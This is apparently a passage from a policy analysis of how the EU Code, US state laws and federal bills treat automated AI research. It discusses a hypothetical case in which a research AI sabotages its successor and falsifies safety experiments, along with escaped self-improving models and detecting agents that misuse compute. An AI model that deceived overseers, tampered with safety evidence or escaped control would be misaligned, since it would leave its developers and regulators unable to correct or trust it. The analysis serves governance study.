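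Another weakness is that the Code lets a company skip some outside testing and regular updates for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and must have no known differences that would make it more dangerous. A successfully sabotaged model could still meet the second condition, because nobody would know about the sabotage. The exemption would rarely cover a much more capable successor, but it might cover a smaller model or a refreshed version of an old one.

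Whether the company has lost control of the successor depends on the definition. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed 130 works and found that some definitions refer to losing reliable direction or oversight, while others require having no clear way to regain control. A company that could still delete the successor and train a new one would have lost control only under the first, broader kind of definition. The Code uses a version of this kind, so it covers the sabotage before the damage becomes irreversible.

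The state laws cover the same sabotage only if it could foreseeably contribute to a disaster that meets their minimum for casualties or damage. Apollo Research distinguishes minor "deviations" from "bounded" losses of control, which cause great damage and are hard to contain, and "strict" ones, which end in human extinction. Deviations alone would not meet the states' minimum.

The state duties can begin earlier than the EU's, however, because they also cover a research system that the company never sells.

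If the company discovers the sabotage, it may have to report it to both states, because a falsified safety experiment is a good example of the deception that their incident rules cover. In New York, the 72-hour reporting period begins once the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait until it is certain. Sabotage that has not yet hurt anyone might not be a serious incident under the Code, but it could be a "near miss", which may oblige the company to reassess its framework and update its report on the model.

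Illinois requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). California and New York lack this check. The governor signed the Illinois law in July (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). An auditor who does not rely on the company's own AI researchers would be valuable here, but an annual audit could easily come after the successor's release.

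### Case C: a company that keeps its best model to itself

In this scenario, the research agents build a model far stronger than anything on sale, and the company keeps it for its own use. The model follows instructions, and the company uses it to take business from rivals, break into their systems and persuade legislators to vote for laws that favour the company.

The Code briefly mentions "concentration of power" in a list of examples that also includes risks to economic security and democratic processes, but the company still decides whether any of these counts as a systemic risk of its model.

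A company has less choice about two methods of gaining power, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, because both are mandatory risks under the Code. The Code's description of manipulation includes using persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs of high-stakes decision-makers. Its glossary defines the use of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors", so running the campaign itself does not exempt the company. The Code therefore covers some ways of gaining power more firmly than the power itself. A company that outperformed its rivals in ordinary business would be using neither method.

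All this helps only if the EU's duties apply to the model, and they probably do not if the company never releases it. The AI Office might still learn something from reports on the company's weaker products, because those reports must describe how more advanced models may differ from current ones.

The state laws hardly apply. The model does not evade its developer's control, and the break-ins have human oversight because the company orders them. Both New York's and California's acts also exclude lost share value from their definitions of damage. New York's act does require a large developer to disclose anyone who owns at least 5% of it if it is privately held, or at least 50% if it is publicly traded. The state would learn from these disclosures who stood to gain from the model, but not what the model could do.

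The usual remedies may make things worse. The Code's response to an unacceptable risk includes keeping a model off the market and securing it against theft. But the company's power comes from being the only one with the model, so it could take both steps and increase its lead. Restricting the company's own use of the model would help more, and Measure 4.2 makes acceptable risk a condition of use. IFP suggests that when research automation becomes too risky, companies should have incentives to move staff and computing power towards spreading existing AI abilities more widely.

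### What each set of rules requires

The table assumes that the developer does at least some of its work in New York.

| Case and rules | Assessment | Threshold | Safeguard | Report | Earliest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the Code | For weapons and cyber offence, not for speed | For weapons and cyber offence | If a model's risk is unacceptable | Forecasts and Model Reports | When the company updates its forecasts |
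| A, state laws | Once a link to a catastrophe is foreseeable | The developer's choice | Only what the framework promises | Summaries of risk assessments | Probably when a later model becomes dangerous |
| B, the Code | Yes, for loss of control | Yes, but not necessarily for research ability | If the risk is unacceptable | Model Report | Before research use if the model will be sold; otherwise with its successor |
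| B, state laws | If it could lead to a catastrophe | The developer's choice | Only what the framework promises | Internal-use summaries; possibly an incident report | When internal use begins |
| C, the Code | For hacking and manipulation; for power only if the company adds it | For hacking and manipulation | If the risk is unacceptable | Indirectly, in reports on other models | Possibly never, if the model stays private |
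| C, state laws | Not for power | None for power | None for power | Ownership details in New York | No point specific to this danger |

### Arguments for keeping AI research within other risks

The Code's drafters made the main argument in 2024, when they wrote that capabilities are not risks in themselves. This is true of case A, where the virus kills people, not the research. But several of the Code's mandatory risks are also one step removed from harm. Its entries for weapons and cyber offence include lowering the barriers for attackers, and loss of control can occur before a model injures anyone. A risk called "AI progress that outruns safeguards" would be no further removed from harm. The drafters' argument is a good reason not to list research ability by itself, but it does not rule out listing the danger it creates.

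Another argument is that the Code requires a full assessment of every new model before release, which will check dangerous abilities against their own thresholds, whatever produced them. If research speeds up, companies will have to do more assessments. This argument works fairly well for the virus-capable model in case A, but less well in case B, where the research system may have tampered with the evidence for the next assessment.

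It also fails if a model leaves the company. Clymer and colleagues warn that a stolen or escaped model might keep improving itself and become extremely dangerous months or years later. No company would test the improved versions before release. At the time of the theft, the model might be below every threshold for weapons and cyber offence, and its ability to do AI research would be the main reason to guard it. Clymer and colleagues call such rapid self-improvement speculative, but a company has to improve its security before a theft, so it cannot wait for proof that a stolen model would improve this quickly.

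IFP warns that slowing frontier AI could delay economic growth and new cures. It wants any intervention to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. Hugging Face raised a related concern about the Code's first draft, which still listed automated research as a separate risk. It argued that focusing heavily on some of the draft's categories would leave too few resources for risks better supported by recent evidence.

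Adding automated research to California's definition of catastrophic risk would require companies to assess and disclose more, but would not by itself stop a project. Adding it to the Code's mandatory list would be more demanding, because a company could proceed only if it judged the risk acceptable. The concern about hindering useful work is therefore a stronger objection to changing the Code than to changing state law.

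IFP nevertheless supports carefully chosen thresholds. It argues that people who disagree about how far automation will go might still agree on what should happen if it reaches a given level. It expects that without such preparation, public pressure after an incident would lead to hasty measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

### Arguments for a separate category

Early warning is the best reason for a separate category. Clymer and colleagues write that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If AI progress tripled in speed, two years would bring as much progress as six used to, so a warning that arrived with the first dangerous model would come far too late to prepare those practices.

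Clymer and colleagues propose two thresholds. A company reaches the lower one when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. The higher one concerns AI that could quickly (for example, within a year) improve itself or other systems to catastrophic capabilities, with only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. A government that learned a company had reached the lower threshold might have time to prepare for the higher one. Clymer and colleagues describe both as tools for communication, not triggers for action, so the warning need not lead to a halt.

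Such a warning could be false. IFP notes that even full automation might only keep AI progress at its present rate, and Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never cross their higher threshold. This uncertainty, like the difficulty of measurement, is a reason to attach only light duties to an early threshold. The warning would also be less useful in the EU than in the US, because the Code already requires forecasts for weapons and cyber abilities.

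The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls the threat from automated research time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively. Regular reviews could easily fall behind. If a company's progress tripled in speed, it would make three years' worth of progress between annual reviews of its framework and nine months' worth between quarterly summaries to the states. The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years, which would allow up to six years' worth. New York's new office can recommend changes to the RAISE Act, but its first annual report is not due until January 2028. ARI argues that transparency and slow standard-setting may not be enough in a fast-moving field, and that any federal law should include emergency powers.

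Some of the Code's deadlines depend on events rather than the calendar. Companies must reassess their frameworks sooner if they have reason to think them inadequate, and must run lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. The Code's examples of trigger points include elapsed time, training compute and stages of development, none of which directly measures ability. If automated researchers found ways to get three times as much from the same chips, a trigger based on training compute would come no sooner. A company can choose better triggers, but it has less reason to do so if no listed risk concerns the speed of research.

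Gradual acceleration also fits poorly with the single-incident condition in AGORA's text of SB 53. Clymer and colleagues say that adaptation lag is arguably a problem already and could grow much worse as AI development accelerates. This lag has no obvious starting date. If the law is concerned with the disaster at the end, it could still cover a slow process that leads to one sudden disaster, such as the virus in case A. That reading would not cover thousands of smaller cyberattacks, or a company that gains power one contract at a time.

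A separate category would also need the right definition. In 2024, as Clymer and colleagues recount, an international group of scientists called for a red line against AI systems that improve themselves or other AI systems without explicit human approval and help. That red line would not cover case A, because people approve all of the company's research, and it might not cover case B, because people might approve the sabotaged training run without knowing what was wrong with it.

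Apollo Research considers methods based on capabilities too immature for systematic governance and would instead look first at where a company uses an AI system. It treats AI research as a possible high-stakes setting, like the military or critical infrastructure, in which a system should have only the tools and permissions it needs. In case B, this could mean that a system designing experiments cannot edit training data or safety records. This approach would do little about case A, where the agents use every permission as intended, or case C, where the company gives the orders.

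The case for a separate category is therefore strongest for fast progress under good supervision, which the loss of control category does not cover. The Code already has a suitable place for sabotage, and adding a tier for research ability within loss of control would close most of the remaining gap. Addressing a company's private power would require a rule about how people use an obedient model, which adding automated research to a list of risks would not provide.

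## Proposals to write automated AI research into law

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to IFP, the request rests on the claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow it down would help. IFP thinks there is real evidence for the claim about automation, while the other two rest more on qualitative arguments. The employees did not say what pacing would mean in law.

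Members of Congress and advocacy groups have proposed more specific rules. Some would make developers report how far they have automated their research, some would impose consequences once developers cross a threshold, and a few would ban automated AI research. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. The Center for American Progress wants a joint House-Senate select committee on AI, which would not itself impose any duty on developers.

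### The Great American AI Act

The broadest federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), does not name AI research as a risk. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their discussion draft on June 4 to collect comments before introducing it, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US House lawmakers release draft bill to regulate AI*. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

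The draft defines catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage figures as California's SB 53 and nearly the same list of conduct. The list does not include building other AI models, so a developer would have to address automated research only as a possible cause of one of the listed harms, as in California.

In other respects the draft is stricter than SB 53. It doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so many small cyberattacks could together count as a catastrophe if models carried them out without meaningful oversight. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a model, or any failure of its safeguards, within 15 days, even if nobody was hurt. This requirement would probably have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face. Twice a year, a licensed outside auditor would check whether each large developer was following its framework and whether the framework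 was adequate. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately, so a violation lasting 90 days could cost $90 million.

The draft would also let the Commerce Department issue regulations on thresholds and methods for assessing catastrophic risk. The department could arguably use this power to require tests of research ability, on the grounds that automated research can lead to the listed harms.

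But the auditors' standard is poorly suited to automated research. Under the draft, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its automated researchers to cure diseases could claim benefits large enough to outweigh almost any risk, and an auditor would have little basis for disputing the estimate.

### What preemption would do to state law

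Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The draft would stop states from having or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could keep laws that apply to everyone, such as California's general whistleblower law, and laws about what happens after a developer deploys a model.

California would probably lose its rules on assessing models during training and on protecting unreleased weights, but it would probably keep the duty to publish a report when a model comes out. Its rules on internal use are harder to classify. For preemption purposes, the draft defines deploying a model as making it available for use, without requiring users to be outside the company. California could argue that a company deploys a model when it gives it to its own researchers, which would leave the state free to regulate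 that use. The company could reply that its researchers are using the model to develop another one, so the state is regulating development.

When AI does the research, using one model is part of developing the next, so "use" and "development" would both be accurate descriptions. A court would have to decide which matters more, and California's quarterly summaries on internal use might depend on its decision.

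Developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal framework, but preemption would begin immediately unless the final text delayed it. So for up to a year, a company might not be required by state or federal law to have a framework for models in development. Preemption and the federal duties would both expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Until then, state attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue under the federal law.

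### Disclosure

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation from August 2026, contains the most detailed reporting rule. It would cover any developer that has begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A start-up could meet this test before selling anything, but California's main duties would not apply to it because they depend on revenue.

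Every quarter, covered developers would send a federal regulator confidential figures on how far they had automated their AI research. They would have four business days to report any material change between filings. ARI adapted this schedule from the reports that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The main figure would be the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each of several broad categories. Developers could supplement it with their own estimates, such as how many hours of human research the AI had replaced. Relying mainly on computing power is sensible because an inspector can check computing records much more easily than staff impressions.

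A company could try to lower its figures by putting a person nominally in charge of each agent. ARI would therefore also require it to report what share of the agents' output people had examined, and whether its oversight met a set test. The test's conditions include that people can intervene before an agent's work feeds into other research, and that supervisors have time to assess each action properly. A supervisor reviewing 400 outputs in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, which is presumably too little time to meet the test.

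ARI would penalise knowingly false statements and missing records, but never a truthful disclosure by itself. This would remove one reason for a company to understate how much of its AI research is automated. The company would still have some reason to understate it, because the regulator could use its filings to demand more reporting or to write the next set of standards.

IFP would require less. Its second recommendation is that Congress require transparency about how developers manage the risks of automated research, along with incident reporting, whistleblower protection and publication of the documents that describe how a model should behave. But it would leave the measurements voluntary, including how often people review AI work and how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments compared with human-designed ones. IFP hopes that employees and industry bodies will persuade companies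 to publish such figures, as they once published details of how they trained their models.

ARI has the better argument on this point. Anthropic redacted METR's report to avoid helping competitors, a reason for withholding information that applies to voluntary publication but not to a confidential filing. OpenAI, which published its own blueprint for federal legislation in June, also favours mandatory tracking of self-improvement, but wants it done publicly.

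Several bills in Congress overlap with these plans. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, comes closest to treating automated AI research as a separate danger. According to IFP, it would require developers to report on an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The words "when unprompted" could exclude most cases, since models usually do research when someone tells them to.

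The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to explain how they review risks before using a model internally. Developers would also have to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These duties closely resemble those in California and New York, and none requires a company to disclose how much research it has automated.

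Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in August in direct response to the employees' statement. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides's office, describes three changes at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. CAISI would track how well AI systems can build their successors, and its pre-release tests would have to measure that ability directly. It could also ask developers how much work their AI does without human review and how they calculated the figure. This power would come from testing agreements between CAISI and the companies, so it may be of little use against a company that declines to sign one.

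### Thresholds with consequences

A disclosure rule gives the government information but doesn't specify what should happen next. ARI's blueprint partly addresses this by requiring every developer's framework to cover automated AI research as one of five risks. The developer would have to set thresholds for that risk, based on how a model behaves or scores in tests, and state how it would respond if a model reached one. Anthropic's pace test might not qualify as a threshold unless the regulator accepted a trend in benchmark scores as a test result.

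The regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and could not lower the margin of safety later. If the federal minimum were a doubling in the speed of research, a company close to that point could not raise its threshold to a tripling, though SB 53 would allow this. Government examiners would check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough.

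ARI would also require developers to state in advance when they would stop developing or using a model. In an emergency, senior officials could order a halt, which would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to do so. This standard would suit a case in which an AI system was caught sabotaging its successor. Officials would find it much harder to obtain an order against a company making very fast progress under careful supervision, because the harm might still be months away.

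IFP proposes redirecting research that becomes too risky. CAISI would write guidelines that set thresholds for unacceptable risk, the level of human oversight that automated research needs, and the balance between work on new capabilities and work on control. If research passed a threshold, the government and companies would consider moving researchers and chips out of the riskiest research. Those resources could go to serving customers, developing new applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defences.

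Where the resources go matters because a rule that restricted only one model could leave the total amount of automated research almost unchanged. When OpenAI restricted its Astra-class models, most of the freed computing power went to other models. IFP would try to prevent this by specifying which uses are acceptable, but it has not proposed specific thresholds or said what incentives would make companies comply. The guidelines would be voluntary, and IFP does not think current levels of automation justify moving resources.

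Clymer and colleagues proposed four safeguards in 2025, after a two-day workshop with 20 experts. Two of them should be in place by the time AI does most of a company's research and engineering:

- Staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains its models, tests them and establishes that they are safe, without relying on AI to judge the evidence unless they have compelling reasons to trust it.
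- The company should be able to detect AI agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting a training run without permission, and should be able to shut them down.

The other two should be in place by the time AI could rapidly improve itself or other systems to catastrophic capabilities:

- The company should quickly tell its home government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models it uses only internally.
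- Its security should stop both very well-resourced attackers and its own AI systems from stealing its models.

These were goals for developers, so lawmakers would have to turn them into duties that an inspector could check. A company's ability to detect misuse of its chips is fairly easy to test, because an inspector could start an unauthorised run and see whether the company noticed. Understanding is harder to test, though an inspector might ask an engineer to explain, without AI help, how the company had looked for hidden goals in its latest model. The safeguards would be most useful against sabotage. They would not limit the speed of research, though early disclosure might give a government more time to prepare.

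### Bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and unveiled it on September 23. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

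The bill would affect automated research mainly through its list of six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once, without defining it. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these characteristics, including for internal use. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, including for reckless violations. Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, a term that usually means forced dissolution.

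Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would instead impose a conditional ban. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, relies on CNBC's account of a summary that Khanna shared in late September, when he was planning to introduce the bill. The bill would prohibit recursive self-improvement, and it would also forbid a model to alter its basic goals or the mechanisms for containing it and switching it off. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would also license the training and release of models, and independent auditors inside every frontier company would report to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards or logging could face criminal penalties.

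Casar has since suggested a narrower law. On November 6, the day after METR published its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He later told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on this one subject would be an important priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the bill with Sanders, so the narrower proposal does not yet have its own definition.

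The table compares the main proposals. A related bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down, but it would not regulate research itself. Rep. Lieu's office announced the bill in July.

| Proposal | Trigger | Main duty | Enforcer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | A model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; pass audits twice a year | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general | Discussion draft |
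| ARI's blueprint | A model of at least 10^26 operations and $100 million in yearly training costs | Report on automation every quarter; set thresholds for AI research | A federal regulator | Proposal |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | An internal model shows, unprompted, that it can speed up or automate AI research | Report it | Federal government | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Internal use or a safety incident | Report on catastrophic risk | Commerce Department | Introduced |
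| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | A testing agreement with CAISI | Answer requests for automation figures | CAISI | Introduced |
| IFP's guidelines | A risk threshold that CAISI would set | Consider moving resources to safer work | None | Proposal |
| Four safeguards of Clymer and colleagues | AI does most research, or could rapidly become catastrophic | Understanding, detection, disclosure and security | None | Proposal |
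| Human Control Over AI Act | A model recursively self-improves | Stop until an agency approves | A new agency, with criminal penalties | Announced in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A system has any precursor characteristic | Do not build, own, fund or use it | A new department, with criminal penalties | Introduced |

### An agent that tunes a training run overnight

Suppose an engineer goes home for the night and leaves an AI agent to find good settings for a training run, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. The agent runs 40 trials of 15 minutes each on 64 chips, using 640 chip-hours, and finds settings that make training 5% more efficient. This is ordinary work that simpler software has done automatically for many years.

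Under ARI's rule, the company would add the 640 chip-hours to its quarterly total for autonomous work and would not have to file anything that morning. If it had 100,000 research chips running constantly, it would use 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter, and the agent's 640 would be about 0.0003% of that. If a thousand engineers did the same every night, their agents would use 57.6 million chip-hours, or about 27% of the company's research computing. The regulator would then learn of a large change in how the company does research, even though each agent's nightly work was a small part of it.

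The oversight test would depend on what the agent did with its results. A person could intervene before the work took effect if the agent waited for the engineer to approve the settings, but not if it started the main training run at four in the morning. A company that began allowing agents to start runs without approval throughout its research might have to report a material change within four business days. ARI would leave the exact meaning of "material" to regulations, so the boundary is unclear here too, but a mistake would result in a late or unnecessary filing.

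The Sanders-Casar bill would ban systems based on what they have the capacity to do, so what the agent did that night would hardly matter. On a broad reading, a system that can design, run and compare training experiments is illegal because it can automate part of AI research, while on a narrow reading it would have to be able to automate the whole process. Reason does not report any required share of the work that would settle the question, and the phrase "greatly accelerate" is no more precise. The sponsors have said that current models can automate research to build smarter AI, which supports the broad reading.

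A hospital that used the same model to summarise patient records would, like the engineer's company, be using a system with the banned capacity, even though it had never trained a model. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, and a developer could hardly claim not to know about an ability that the bill's sponsors had described in public.

Khanna's proposal concerns self-improvement as an activity, so it would not cover the hospital, but it would be hard to apply to the agent. The agent improves the training of another model, which may later tune the training of a third, rather than changing itself. A regulator would have to decide whether this counts as a model improving itself, and whether it still counts when the engineer gives approval each morning. If approval is enough to avoid the ban, a company could have someone approve every run without reading the plan. If it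 is not, the ban could cover most of the work that leading companies already do.

Supporters of a ban could reply that a new agency would clarify the terms, as agencies often do. This reply works better for a licensing rule than for a crime with a 20-year sentence, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids.

A narrower ban could avoid some of these problems by prohibiting a specific action, such as an AI system starting a training run of more than 10^23 operations before a named employee has reviewed the plan. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, the agent's overnight trials add up to about 2 × 10^21 operations, well below the limit, while a frontier model's main training run would far exceed it. A company could still divide a large project into many small runs, so the rule would also need to limit total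 operations. It would need something like ARI's oversight test as well, to stop employees from approving plans they had not read. The rule would help against sabotage but do little about fast progress under good supervision.

### Lost benefits and competition with China

A ban on automated research could delay medical treatments, scientific discoveries and economic growth. In defense of pacing, IFP argues that a company could limit the riskiest research and still improve its models much faster than it does today. Researchers and chips could also move to applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. This argument is convincing if the rule covers a small part of research. It does little to defend the Sanders-Casar bill, because a model that is illegal because of its research ability is also illegal to use for medicine. Delay is a weak objection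 to disclosure rules, since a company can file quarterly reports without stopping any experiments.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, accepts some of the reasons for the Sanders-Casar bill but opposes the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) writes that the US certainly needs an AI agency and may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, but he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

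A rule that binds only American companies could help their Chinese competitors. IFP takes this concern seriously. It says the US could probably already enforce domestic rules through the threat of legal action, but an international agreement would need better ways to check compliance. It therefore recommends research on verification technology, including a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. It also wants tighter controls on chip exports, to preserve the American lead and allow more time to manage the risks. Both bans would make international agreements and export controls part of US policy, but the Sanders-Casar ban would not depend on other countries agreeing.

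There is some evidence that agreement is possible. Clymer's co-authors from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and Tsinghua University endorsed the same four safeguards as their Western colleagues. However, these researchers do not speak for the Chinese government, and the safeguards are not binding. IFP suggests that the US and China use their existing dialogue to write joint guidelines, which would be a modest next step.

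On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that the UK would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, but the compact so far contains only principles and sets no threshold for automated research. He has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.
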